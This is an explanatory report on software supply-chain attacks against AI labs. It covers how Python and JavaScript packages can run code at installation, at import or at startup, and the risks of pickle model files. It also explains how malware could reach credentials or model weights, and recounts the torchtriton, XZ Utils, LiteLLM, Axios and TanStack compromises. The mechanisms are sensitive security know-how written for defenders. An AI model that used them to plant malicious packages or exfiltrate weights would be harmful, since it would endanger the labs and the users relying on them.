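# Software supply-chain attacks on AI labs: why third-party dependencies are hard to secure

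## How outside software reaches an AI lab, and what an attacker can gain

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker changes something the target is going to download anyway, such as a code library or a developer tool, rather than breaking into the target's network. The target then installs the altered version. Like other software companies, AI labs face this risk because most of the code they run was written by others, much of it in open-source projects.

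A dependency is any outside software that a program needs to run or be built. Programmers usually download dependencies as packages from public services called registries. PyPI is the main registry for Python, the language used in most machine-learning research, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. A package's maintainers are the people with permission to change it and publish new versions.

### One install command

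Suppose a researcher wants to try a new tool for cleaning training data and types "pip install" followed by the tool's name. Python's standard installer, pip, downloads the package of that name from PyPI. Anyone with an account can publish on PyPI, and nobody reviews the code first.

The package lists the other packages it needs, and each of those has its own list. Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies*, distinguish direct dependencies, which a project declares itself, from transitive dependencies, which are the dependencies of its dependencies. The installer fetches the transitive ones automatically, so a researcher who asked for one package may get dozens and know the names of very few. Organisations often don't know everything they depend on either. Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, an Oxford research centre,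 gathered 18 people from 13 organisations for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), and 78% of the participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The sample was tiny and not drawn specifically from AI labs.

For every package on the list, pip must also choose a version, and according to its documentation it prefers later versions to older ones. The same command can therefore install different code from one day to the next. Pinning prevents this by fixing each dependency to one exact version, ideally identified by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The pip documentation's *Secure installs* describes a hash-checking mode in which pip refuses any package, including transitive dependencies, that has no hash in the user's own list. A hash sent by PyPI with the file would not be enough, because anyone who could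 replace the file could also replace the hash. This mode is optional, and by default pip does not check for remote tampering.

The package's code can then run, possibly during installation. Python packages come either pre-built or as source code. To install a source package, pip builds it on the researcher's machine by running a program that the package's author wrote. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* points out that this program has the user's permissions and can read, for example, the user's SSH keys (the files that log a person in to remote machines). Pre-built packages skip this step, and pip has an option to install only those. JavaScript packages can carry install scripts that have the same effect, but GitHub, the code-hosting company that runs npm, announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that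 version 12 of the npm installer no longer runs dependencies' scripts unless the user explicitly allows them.

Attackers like to run malicious code at installation because it works even if the victim never uses the package. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of malicious packages from past attacks, found that 56% triggered their malicious code on installation and 43% when a program ran them. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) analyzed 370 Python packages and found 155 cases of execution at installation and 25 at import. Both collections contain only detected packages, and install scripts are an obvious place to look, so less obvious triggers may well be more common than these numbers suggest.

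Importing a package is one of the less obvious ways for outside code to run. When a program imports a package, Python executes the package's top-level code. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) lists reading files, contacting the network, starting other processes and loading compiled libraries among the things this code can do before the program calls any of the package's functions. Importing one package also triggers the imports inside it, so code from its transitive dependencies can run too.

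The least known trigger is the start of Python itself. A package can place a .pth file in the folder where Python keeps installed packages. These configuration files are meant to list extra folders for Python to search, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". According to the Python documentation's *site* page, such lines run every time Python starts, whether or not the package will be used. A tool that a researcher installed and forgot can therefore still run its code when an unrelated Python program starts. Refusing source packages doesn't prevent this, since pre-built packages can also contain .pth files. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), a proposal to change this mechanism, cites recent supply-chain attacks that used it. Python 3.15 begins to phase out the executable lines and replaces them with a separate file that names a function to call at startup. The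 new file is easier to audit, but Warsaw concedes that a malicious package can still use it to run code.

However a package's code starts running, the operating system treats it like any other program the researcher started. The code can open every file the researcher can, without a consent prompt.

### Update fast or update slowly

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), separates attacks, where someone alters software before delivery, from vulnerabilities, which are unintended flaws that an attacker can exploit. A malicious release is a version of a package that contains code an attacker planted. A vulnerability in a legitimate package can do much the same damage. Chen and Li examined 20 published vulnerabilities that take effect while Python is loading a legitimate package, and 14 of them let an attacker run arbitrary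 code.

Updating quickly protects a lab from known vulnerabilities but exposes it to malicious releases. Once a vulnerability in an old version is published, attackers can read about it too, and the lab remains exposed until it installs the fix. That can take a long time. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, was as many as twelve layers down in some programs' dependencies, and the fix had to pass up through those layers. A malicious release, by contrast, is usually the newest version, and it is most dangerous in the hours or days before someone notices it and the registry removes it. Labs that wait longer than that to update never receive it, but a lab that freezes all its versions also keeps their old flaws.

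A common compromise is a minimum release age, a rule that refuses any package version published less than a set time ago, with an exception for known security fixes. In July 2026, GitHub made this the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. Dependabot waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing an ordinary update, but proposes security updates at once. The delay helps only if someone else, perhaps a scanner or an early user, finds the planted code within those three days, so code that stays hidden longer still gets through.

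### How bad code gets into a package

To reach a lab this way, an attacker has to get its staff to install a malicious package. There are five main routes.

- The attacker publishes a package under a lookalike name, perhaps one typing error away from a popular package, and waits for people to mistype or misremember.
- Many companies keep private packages on an internal server. In dependency confusion, the attacker registers the same name on the public registry with a higher version number, and an installer that consults both places may choose the public one.
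- Phishing or a stolen password can give the attacker a maintainer's account, and with it the power to publish a new version of a package that many people already trust.
- A build pipeline (often called CI/CD) is the automated system that tests, builds, signs and publishes a project's software. An attacker who gets code running inside it can publish through the project's own official channel without stealing anybody's password, which, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* recounts, is what happened to the JavaScript project TanStack in May 2026.
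- A contributor does useful work for months or years, earns a maintainer's rights, and then turns out to be hostile.

With a lookalike or a confused name, the victim installs the wrong package. An allowlist, which blocks all software not on an approved list, works fairly well against lookalikes because they aren't on the list. It is much weaker when the right package contains malicious code. For that case, the industry has developed the provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build pipeline produced a package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded standard for these statements and for the integrity of the build behind them. An attestation can expose a release that an attacker built outside the official pipeline and uploaded from a hijacked account. It doesn't expose malicious code that a maintainer put into the official source, because the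 package really was built from that source.

One successful attack also tends to enable others. GitHub describes a common pattern in which malware searches the machines it reaches for credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system), which the attackers then use to publish malicious versions of more packages.

### Why research machines are harder to protect

Much of AI research consists of trying things out, so examining every new dependency is harder for a research team than for a team that maintains a payment system and rarely needs one. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) attributes the special security problem of research infrastructure to the "diverse and rapidly evolving nature of workloads", and adds that it is sometimes vital to allow exceptions to the rules. Code released with last week's paper has no track record, and a strict minimum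 release age would block it just when a researcher wants it.

Pre-release builds make the problem worse. Researchers install them to get a new feature or support for new hardware, and a nightly build is only a few hours old. The fake "torchtriton" package of December 2022, which Plexal and GCSCC list among their examples, reached people through the nightly builds of PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building AI models. Notebooks, the documents in which researchers run code piece by piece, can also contain their own install commands, often without version numbers. Running a colleague's notebook can therefore install whatever those package names point to that day.

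The Python code runs on top of many layers of software for the GPUs, the chips that do the training: drivers, compilers, mathematical libraries, and code that lets thousands of chips exchange data. Much of this software arrives already compiled, so people cannot easily read it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) that such binaries may contain compromised code. The GPU software also makes it harder to follow the advice to refuse source packages. Ladisa and colleagues note that developers have to produce a separate pre-built package for each type of machine. GPU code multiplies the number of versions needed, and some specialised packages come only as source.

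AI researchers also download models, some of which are stored in pickle, Python's traditional format for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, and anyone who controls those instructions can make the file run arbitrary code when it is loaded, as *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains. Safer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numbers, but pickle persists, partly because PyTorch users are familiar with it, according to *PickleBall* (2025). *PickleFuzzer* quotes a measurement that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. Some of those repositories also offer a safe format, so the number of pickle files that people actually loaded must be lower. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%)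 of the recently created, popular repositories it examined on the same site. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result from Hugging Face's own scanner, only 21 were labelled "unsafe", but 2,998 were labelled "caution", which leaves the researcher to decide whether to load them.

### What there is to steal, and why a laptop is not enough

Credentials are usually the first thing an attacker can reach. A researcher's machine may hold keys to the lab's code repositories, cloud storage, computing cluster and accounts with outside services, often stored in ordinary files.

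A lab's most valuable asset is probably its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model and, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) stresses, can do so on outside machines without the company's monitoring and safeguards. Labs also guard their research methods, which OpenAI calls "algorithmic secrets," such as training recipes, results of failed experiments, and plans. A company uses signing keys to certify that an application is its own, so a thief could use them to make a counterfeit pass for the real product.

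An attacker might also tamper with a lab's work instead of stealing it. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the hypothetical example of a compromised Python package that silently modifies training data. Tampering may be harder to notice than theft, because theft requires moving data out of the lab, while altered training code could run and finish normally but produce a flawed model.

The weights are the hardest of these assets to reach from a researcher's laptop, since they normally sit on servers in a separate environment. Anthropic's threat model places compromised employee devices and supply-chain attacks in the initial compromise phase. The attacker must then extend that access to the weights and get them out.

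Labs put obstacles at both later steps. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. In 2024, OpenAI described a similar rule requiring approval from several people. Malware on one researcher's laptop cannot supply the second person's approval, but it could wait until the researcher gets access for legitimate work, then act before the permission expires.

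Getting the weights out is difficult because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. If outgoing traffic is limited to one megabyte per second, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic for this reason, but it has not published its actual limits, and in 2025 it called the system preliminary. OpenAI blocks all outgoing connections from its research environment except those to approved destinations. These are the companies' own descriptions, and Anthropic's defences were not designed to stop state attackers who specifically target the company.

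A password or signing key is only a few kilobytes, so bandwidth limits don't prevent its theft. The same is largely true of a written training recipe. This helps explain how a company can lose something important without losing its model weights. In the TanStack attack, malware reached two employee devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware took a limited set of credentials from code repositories that also held signing certificates, but that there was no evidence that the company's intellectual property was compromised.

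A malicious package can also land on the training cluster rather than a laptop, because researchers install much of the same software there. A training job has to read the weights, so a malicious package inside one would start with access that an attacker on a laptop would still have to gain. Only the limits on outgoing traffic could then stop it from sending the weights out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now responds to this kind of danger by isolating its riskier research workloads, so that one compromised workload does not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.

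## Measurements of how much code a lab inherits

No frontier lab publishes a list of the outside software it uses. The available numbers come from public packages and published research code, so they give only a rough idea of a lab's exposure.

### How many packages one install brings

Estimates for Python differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because researchers count different things. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) took 50 popular packages from each of ten registries and worked out their dependencies with each language's own tools. The Python packages averaged 4.2 direct and 6.1 transitive dependencies. The npm packages averaged about 84 in total, although that number includes tools that only a package's own developers need.

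*PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) tried to cover all of PyPI. The researchers collected 616,266 package names and ran the latest version of each through Johnnydep, a tool that uses pip to work out what it would install, without installing it. After about 17 days on four computers, they had results for 378,573 packages. The other 38.6% failed, for example because a package needed a different version of Python or depended on something that no longer existed.

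The packages that did resolve had on average 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies. The transitive figure counts a package every time it appears in the tree, so a date library that twenty packages depend on adds twenty to the count, even though pip installs it once. Arafat's smaller figure is therefore probably closer to the number of dependencies a researcher installs with a typical popular package.

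The longest chain that Mahon and colleagues found belongs to a package with 117 dependencies over 23 levels. The package seems to be a joke or an experiment, because its version requirements encode the rules of Sudoku. The second-longest chain belongs to a real cloud-computing package with 49 dependencies over 22 levels. Chains this deep are very unusual, and the average depth was 2.3 levels.

Mahon and colleagues then checked the dependencies against 67 published vulnerabilities in Python libraries. For each dependency, they compared the versions that a package accepts with the versions that have the flaw. They found that 4,655 packages (1.2%) accepted only flawed versions of a dependency, so every successful install brings one in. Another 141,044 packages (37%) accepted both flawed and unaffected versions, so an install may or may not bring in a flawed one.

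The 37% is weak evidence of actual exposure. On a fresh install pip prefers the newest version, which usually has the fix, so the danger is mainly to machines that already have an old version. The matching program also checked each path through a dependency tree separately, so it could count a flawed version that another requirement in the same tree rules out. About 71% of these packages were counted at least partly because of one library, urllib3, which Python programs use to make web requests. On the other hand, the 67 vulnerabilities are only a small selection, and including more would have produced more matches.

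AI research code uses many packages that are rarely used. For *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues searched the code of 52 open-source language-model projects for import statements. They found 388 different third-party packages, plus 94 modules from Python's standard library. About 60% of all these packages appeared only once, and only 11% appeared more than ten times. If a lab's projects are similar, a short list of approved packages would cover most of what each project imports, but many projects would still need packages that aren't on the list.

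Of the 33 projects with a file listing their dependencies, 25 allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Pinning dependencies to exact versions did not prevent this, as Liu and colleagues found that 19.8% of exact requirements specified a vulnerable version, while 28.5% of looser requirements allowed one. An exact requirement for a vulnerable version is arguably worse, because it forces the installer to use that version.

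### What comes with vLLM

Large AI frameworks bring in many more dependencies than the average Python package. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on GPUs and answering many requests at once, directly requires more than 40 packages in version 0.12.0, according to PyPI Stats' *vllm* page. These include Ray, which distributes work over many machines, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's client libraries. DepScope's *vllm* page lists 89 dependencies for the later version 0.20.0, though some may be optional. Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code, requires far fewer packages. PyPI Stats' *transformers* page lists nine required dependencies for version 5.4.0 and many more optional ones.

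To run vLLM, a lab also needs its transitive dependencies and parts of an operating system. Engineers often package all of this as a container image, a file that holds everything a program needs to start on a new machine. Chainguard's *vllm-openai* inventory of one such image has 617 entries. Chainguard sells secured images, so this is a vendor's count of its own product. The inventory includes both Python and operating-system packages, and at least one library, a video codec, appears under two headings. The number of distinct projects must therefore be somewhat lower, but is probably still in the hundreds.

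A lab may not need all the code in a container image it uses. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, a 2022 study of 15 machine-learning containers, found that unneeded code made up as much as 80% of some of them.

vLLM also changes quickly. According to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* page, 2,336 people contributed 13,022 changes to it in the year to October 2026, or about 36 a day. The same page lists dozens of security advisories for vLLM, including several for flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. A lab cannot safely stay on an old version for long.

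### Who can publish new versions

Most of those contributors cannot publish a release. Ecosyste.ms lists three PyPI accounts that can publish vLLM, while DepScope lists one. But a lab that installs vLLM also trusts the accounts that can publish each of its dependencies.

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) covers 39 common Python libraries, such as web clients and file parsers. Installing all 39 brought in 88 distinct packages with 1.46 million lines of Python code, and 128 PyPI accounts could publish new versions of them. One of the 39 is pydantic, a data-checking library that vLLM requires directly. Installing pydantic brought in five packages, and 14 accounts could publish new versions of those.

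That is about 1.5 accounts per package. At the same ratio, a stack of 300 Python packages would have around 440 accounts. This is a very rough guess, because Ding and Stevens left out heavy numerical software such as PyTorch and NumPy. One person also often maintains several packages, which would lower the total. Taking over any one of those accounts could be enough to publish a malicious release of a package in the stack.

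The number of accounts also leaves out people who can change the source code or the build pipeline, which may publish automatically. Outsiders cannot easily check which pipeline produced a vLLM release. PyPI's *vLLM* page shows that version 0.29.0 came without a provenance attestation, so a lab has no signed statement to check the files against, though they may be genuine. The project also did not use trusted publishing, which lets PyPI accept files directly from a project's build pipeline so that nobody has to store a long-lived upload key.

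### How research software is maintained

Some of the code that AI researchers install comes from academic projects with few resources. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) examined 3,248 GitHub repositories from a directory of research software and from the *Journal of Open Source Software*, which reviews the code it publishes. The study used OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that runs 18 automatic checks on a repository, scores each check from 0 to 10, and averages the scores, with more weight on the checks that matter most for security. The repositories' mean score was 3.5. The Open Source Security Foundation, which maintains the tool, recommends at least 7.

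| Practice | Share of repositories |
|---|---|
| No dangerous patterns in the build pipeline | 98.7% |
| No compiled files among the source code | 91.8% |
| No known unfixed vulnerabilities | 62.8% |
| Tool that proposes dependency updates | 14.5% |
| Full marks for human review of changes | 3.8% |
| Build pipeline's access limited to what it needs | 3.1% |
| Signed releases | 2.6% |

Each percentage covers only the repositories where the check gave a result, and the check for signed releases gave one for just 14% of repositories. Pinning was also rare, with an average score of 0.11 out of 10.

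The common practices in this table mostly involve avoiding something unsafe, while the rare ones need somebody to set them up. Human review also needs a second person, and many academic projects may not have one. An older analysis gave average scores of about 4.8 for both PyPI and npm, but it used a more lenient version of Scorecard, so research software may not be worse than other software.

A low score does not mean that an attack is likely. Scorecard cannot detect whether maintainers use two-factor authentication, which may matter more than several of the things it checks. The sample covers all scientific disciplines, so it is a better guide to the small specialist tools a researcher might try than to PyTorch or vLLM.

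### The chance of at least one malicious release

Even if each package is very unlikely to turn malicious, the risk adds up over a long list. Suppose that each of n packages has a probability p of a malicious release in a given year, and that the packages are independent. One package gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one malicious release is therefore

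1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1%, the chance is about 10% for 100 packages, 46% for 617 (the number of entries in Chainguard's image), and 63% for 1,000. The value of p is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With p = 0.01%, the chance for 1,000 packages is about 10%.

Packages are not independent. One person may publish ten of them, several projects may use the same build tool, and malware that steals credentials from one project can use them to attack the next. Suppose the 1,000 packages fall into 100 groups of ten, each group shares one account, and a thief who takes an account corrupts all ten packages. There are then only 100 independent chances for a compromise, and the probability of a bad year is 10% rather than 63%. The expected number of malicious releases is still one a year, but they arrive ten at a time, so bad years are rarer and much worse.

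The packages also differ in how likely they are to turn malicious. If 990 packages each have a 0.01% chance of turning malicious in a given year and ten others each have a 2% chance, the chance of at least one malicious release that year is about 9% among the 990 and about 18% among the ten. A lab in this position would gain more from examining those ten packages closely than from removing several hundred of the others, but it is hard to know which ten they are.

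Packages also differ in how far the damage would spread. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) maps the dependencies among 13,486 packages related to language models. The five most connected packages have an average of 1,207 links, and a flaw in Transformers could affect more than 1,300 other packages. The map leaves out general-purpose libraries such as urllib3, which can matter just as much. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) includes general-purpose packages and weights them with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that gives a page more weight when important pages link to it. These weights measure a package's importance to the public network. A lab would need to calculate its own, because a package that is minor on PyPI may run on every machine in the lab's training cluster.

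A malicious release harms only those who install it before the registry removes it. If a lab does so with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^n. If a malicious version stays up for 12 hours and a researcher does a fresh, unpinned install once every ten days, q is about 5%. With 1,000 packages and p = 0.1%, that researcher's yearly risk is about 5% instead of 63%.

For a whole lab, q can be much higher. If 100 researchers install at unrelated times, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them gets the malicious version. A build pipeline that downloads the latest versions every hour would almost certainly get it. Pinning and a minimum release age lower q but don't change p.

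### Hidden code and code that never runs

Lists of declared Python packages also miss some of the code that a lab installs, because many packages contain copies of libraries written in other languages, such as OpenSSL, which encrypts network connections. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found such copies in only about 2% of the top 100,000 PyPI packages, but those packages affect 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies. A search for ten known vulnerabilities in bundled libraries found vulnerable copies in the latest versions of 39 packages, and another 312 packages had code that could reach the vulnerable functions through their dependencies. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes how inventories can also miss system libraries that no package declares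 and software that a container image inherits from the image it builds on.

Scanners that match package versions against lists of known vulnerabilities raise many false alarms. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 92% of such findings in manually checked repositories were false positives. Often the program never uses the vulnerable function, so an attacker cannot reach it. Developers may therefore want a tool to identify and dismiss these cases automatically.

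Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested how safe it is to dismiss vulnerabilities in code that an analysis tool classifies as unreachable. They used a tool to trace which functions in two Python programs could ever run, then ran the programs to check. In one, the tool classified 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those ran. In the other, 19 of 24 ran. The error rates are probably higher than usual because these were programs on which the tool disagreed with a map that people had drawn by hand. Even so, a lab that dismisses every "unreachable" vulnerability would probably dismiss some real ones.

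This question matters much less for malicious releases, because an attacker can plant code where it will run even if nobody uses the package.

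## Recorded attacks on packages that AI developers use

Between December 2022 and October 2026, attackers targeted software that AI developers commonly install at least six times. Each time they exploited something that a project or its users already trusted, such as an unclaimed package name, a helpful volunteer, a security scanner or an old key, so they didn't need to break into a registry. Four of the six attacks happened in 2026, and Google describes a series of large supply-chain campaigns in 2025 and the first half of 2026.

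### torchtriton, December 2022

PyTorch's nightly builds need Triton, a compiler that turns Python-like code into GPU programs. In 2022 the PyTorch team distributed its own build of Triton as torchtriton from its download site for nightly builds, but it had not registered that name on PyPI. Around 25 December somebody else registered it and uploaded a malicious package. The usual command for installing a nightly build let pip search both sites, and pip installed the malicious package from PyPI. This was a case of dependency confusion, although the name belonged to an open-source project rather than to a company's private package.

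The malicious copy contained an extra program, which ran when a user's code imported Triton. It read environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys), SSH keys, Git settings and up to 1,000 other files from the user's home folder. It then sent this data out in DNS queries, the lookups computers make to find an internet address. Many firewalls allow DNS queries even when they block other traffic.

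The PyTorch team learned of the package on 30 December and warned everyone who had installed a Linux nightly build with pip over the previous five days. Stable releases of PyTorch did not depend on torchtriton. The package was downloaded more than 2,300 times, according to press reports. A message on the domain that received the data described the attack as security research, and its author promised to delete the files. But a researcher does not need to copy people's SSH keys to prove such a flaw, and nobody else could check that the files were deleted. The PyTorch team replaced torchtriton with pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could claim it.

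### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in nearly every Linux distribution, including those inside the container images that AI developers use. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for many years. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful changes. During 2022, several other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. By early 2023, Jia Tan could publish releases.

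Jia Tan used that right in February 2024 to publish version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor, and followed it with 5.6.1 in March. Most of the malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking it were only in the release archives that Linux distributions download, so a person who read the public source repository could not have seen the whole attack. On some distributions, the program that handles SSH logins indirectly loads XZ's library, and there the backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands without logging in.

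Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also develops the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should have. Freund traced the delay to XZ and published the finding on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release of 5.6.0. By then the backdoor had mostly reached the testing versions of Linux distributions, and it was only a few weeks or months away from the stable versions that run most servers. No victim has been confirmed, and there is no useful download count because people received XZ as part of an operating system. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many security experts suspect a state, reasoning that few criminals would spend more than two years on one project.

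### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. It is an attractive target because an organisation that runs it typically stores its API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers in the gateway.

The attack began with another project, Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub build pipelines. A tag is a movable label attached to one state of the code, so a project that requested an older version of Trivy by its tag could receive the new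 malicious code. Only projects that had pinned a cryptographic hash were safe from the switch.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, a security scanner. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three mistakes that gave attackers a way in through Trivy: the pipeline had not pinned it to a version, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing to PyPI and Docker were stored there permanently. Trivy only needed to read source code, but it could also read those passwords.

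On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen PyPI credential to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 13 minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8. They never changed LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions had malicious code in the gateway's server program, and 1.82.8 added a .pth file that ran the code every time Python started. The malware searched for SSH keys, database passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It sent what it found to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image weren't affected, because that image pinned its dependencies and didn't take LiteLLM from PyPI.

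The attackers' .pth file contained a programming error. It started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how McMahon, a developer at the AI research company FutureSearch, experienced this crash, traced it to the newly installed package, and published the finding. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that without the error the theft would still have been going on unnoticed. That may be too pessimistic, since other people might have spotted the strange domain, but the discovery would surely have taken longer.

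The attackers also tried to hide the warning. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* reports that at 12:44 UTC they flooded the GitHub discussion with automated comments and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". Users who checked the project's page would have found a closed report and hundreds of pointless comments.

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but this is best read as a minimum because it is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes FutureSearch as the first to report the release to PyPI. If both are right, PyPI cannot have blocked the packages by 11:20, about 40 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed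 or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC to check their machines.

Press reports also give about 47,000 downloads, but LiteLLM's notice contains no count.

### The credentials that came to light in August

Five months later, two companies that track stolen data examined what the attackers had collected. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (August 2026), CloudSEK counted credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 compromised build pipelines. Hudson Rock examined a 195-terabyte file and supported the finding a day later. The organisations included Cisco, Samsung, Amazon Web Services and the London Stock Exchange Group. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the keys still worked, although the organisation they belonged to insisted it had replaced them.

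The companies' findings concern credentials, not the terabytes of the organisations' data that the article's headline refers to. An organisation appears on the list because the attackers had a key or password connected to it. Its inclusion does not show whether anyone used that key or password to enter its systems.

CloudSEK's numbers probably cover TeamPCP's wider campaign in March, not just the LiteLLM packages. The 434,000 pipelines are about nine times the 47,000 reported downloads. One download can serve many pipelines, for example through a shared container image, and CloudSEK may have counted each run of a pipeline separately. But the malicious Trivy versions also stole credentials, and they were available to many projects besides LiteLLM.

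### Axios, 31 March 2026

A week after the LiteLLM attack, a different attacker hijacked Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. Datadog Security Labs reports that Axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week and that 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. Axios is not an AI package, but a JavaScript tool for working with AI models can easily install it as a dependency.

The attacker spent about two weeks targeting one maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes Saayman's later account. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, plausible channels and probably fake staff profiles. During a video meeting that followed, apparently with several participants, Saayman got a message that something on the computer was out of date. The "update" was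 a remote-access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the machine, and the attacker used it to reach Saayman's npm account.

On 30 March, the attacker published a package called plain-crypto-js, whose name resembled that of the popular crypto-js. At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, a malicious version of Axios appeared that listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency, and a second followed at about 01:00. Installing either one also installed plain-crypto-js, which downloaded a remote-access trojan for the user's operating system. For projects that used Axios indirectly, the planted code was in a transitive dependency, and even direct users who read only the Axios code would have missed it.

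Outside observers detected the attack at around 01:00, and users reported it on GitHub. The attacker used Saayman's account to delete the reports. At 01:38 another Axios contributor publicly pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the two versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first had appeared. npm removed plain-crypto-js a quarter of an hour later.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the malicious downloads. Axios gets about 100 million downloads a week across all versions, or about 1.8 million in a typical three-hour period. Many of those come from projects that are pinned to an older version, so the number of malicious downloads must be lower, perhaps much lower.

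Google's threat-intelligence group attributed the hijack to UNC1069, which it describes as a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Saayman's account is consistent with this but adds little independent support. Saayman reports only that the approach mimicked one Google had already documented for UNC1069, and other attackers could have copied it.

### The TanStack worm, May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of the project's own account, reports that the attacker did this without stealing any npm token.

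TanStack used trusted publishing, so it could release packages without a stored npm password. When the project's release job ran on GitHub, GitHub gave it a temporary token that certified which project and job was running. npm checked the token and accepted the package. To publish malicious code this way, an attacker had to get inside the real release job while the token existed.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) lists the three weaknesses that made this attack possible. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project, and many projects run automatic checks on each proposal. TanStack ran some of these checks in an unsafe mode that gave a stranger's code access to the project's own resources, including a cache where the pipeline kept files from earlier runs to save time. The attacker's proposal put malicious files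 into the cache. When the release job later loaded those files, they read the temporary token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the compromised packages.

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations. OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) reproduces TanStack's security advisory, which confirms that the packages were published under the project's genuine publisher identity and that the attacker had not modified the release workflow. The blog post *TanStack and the provenance gap* explains that the normal publishing process signs each package and attaches an attestation automatically, so the attacker didn't have to forge one. The attestation correctly named TanStack's repository and release job, but it had no field to record that an outsider had put files in the cache.

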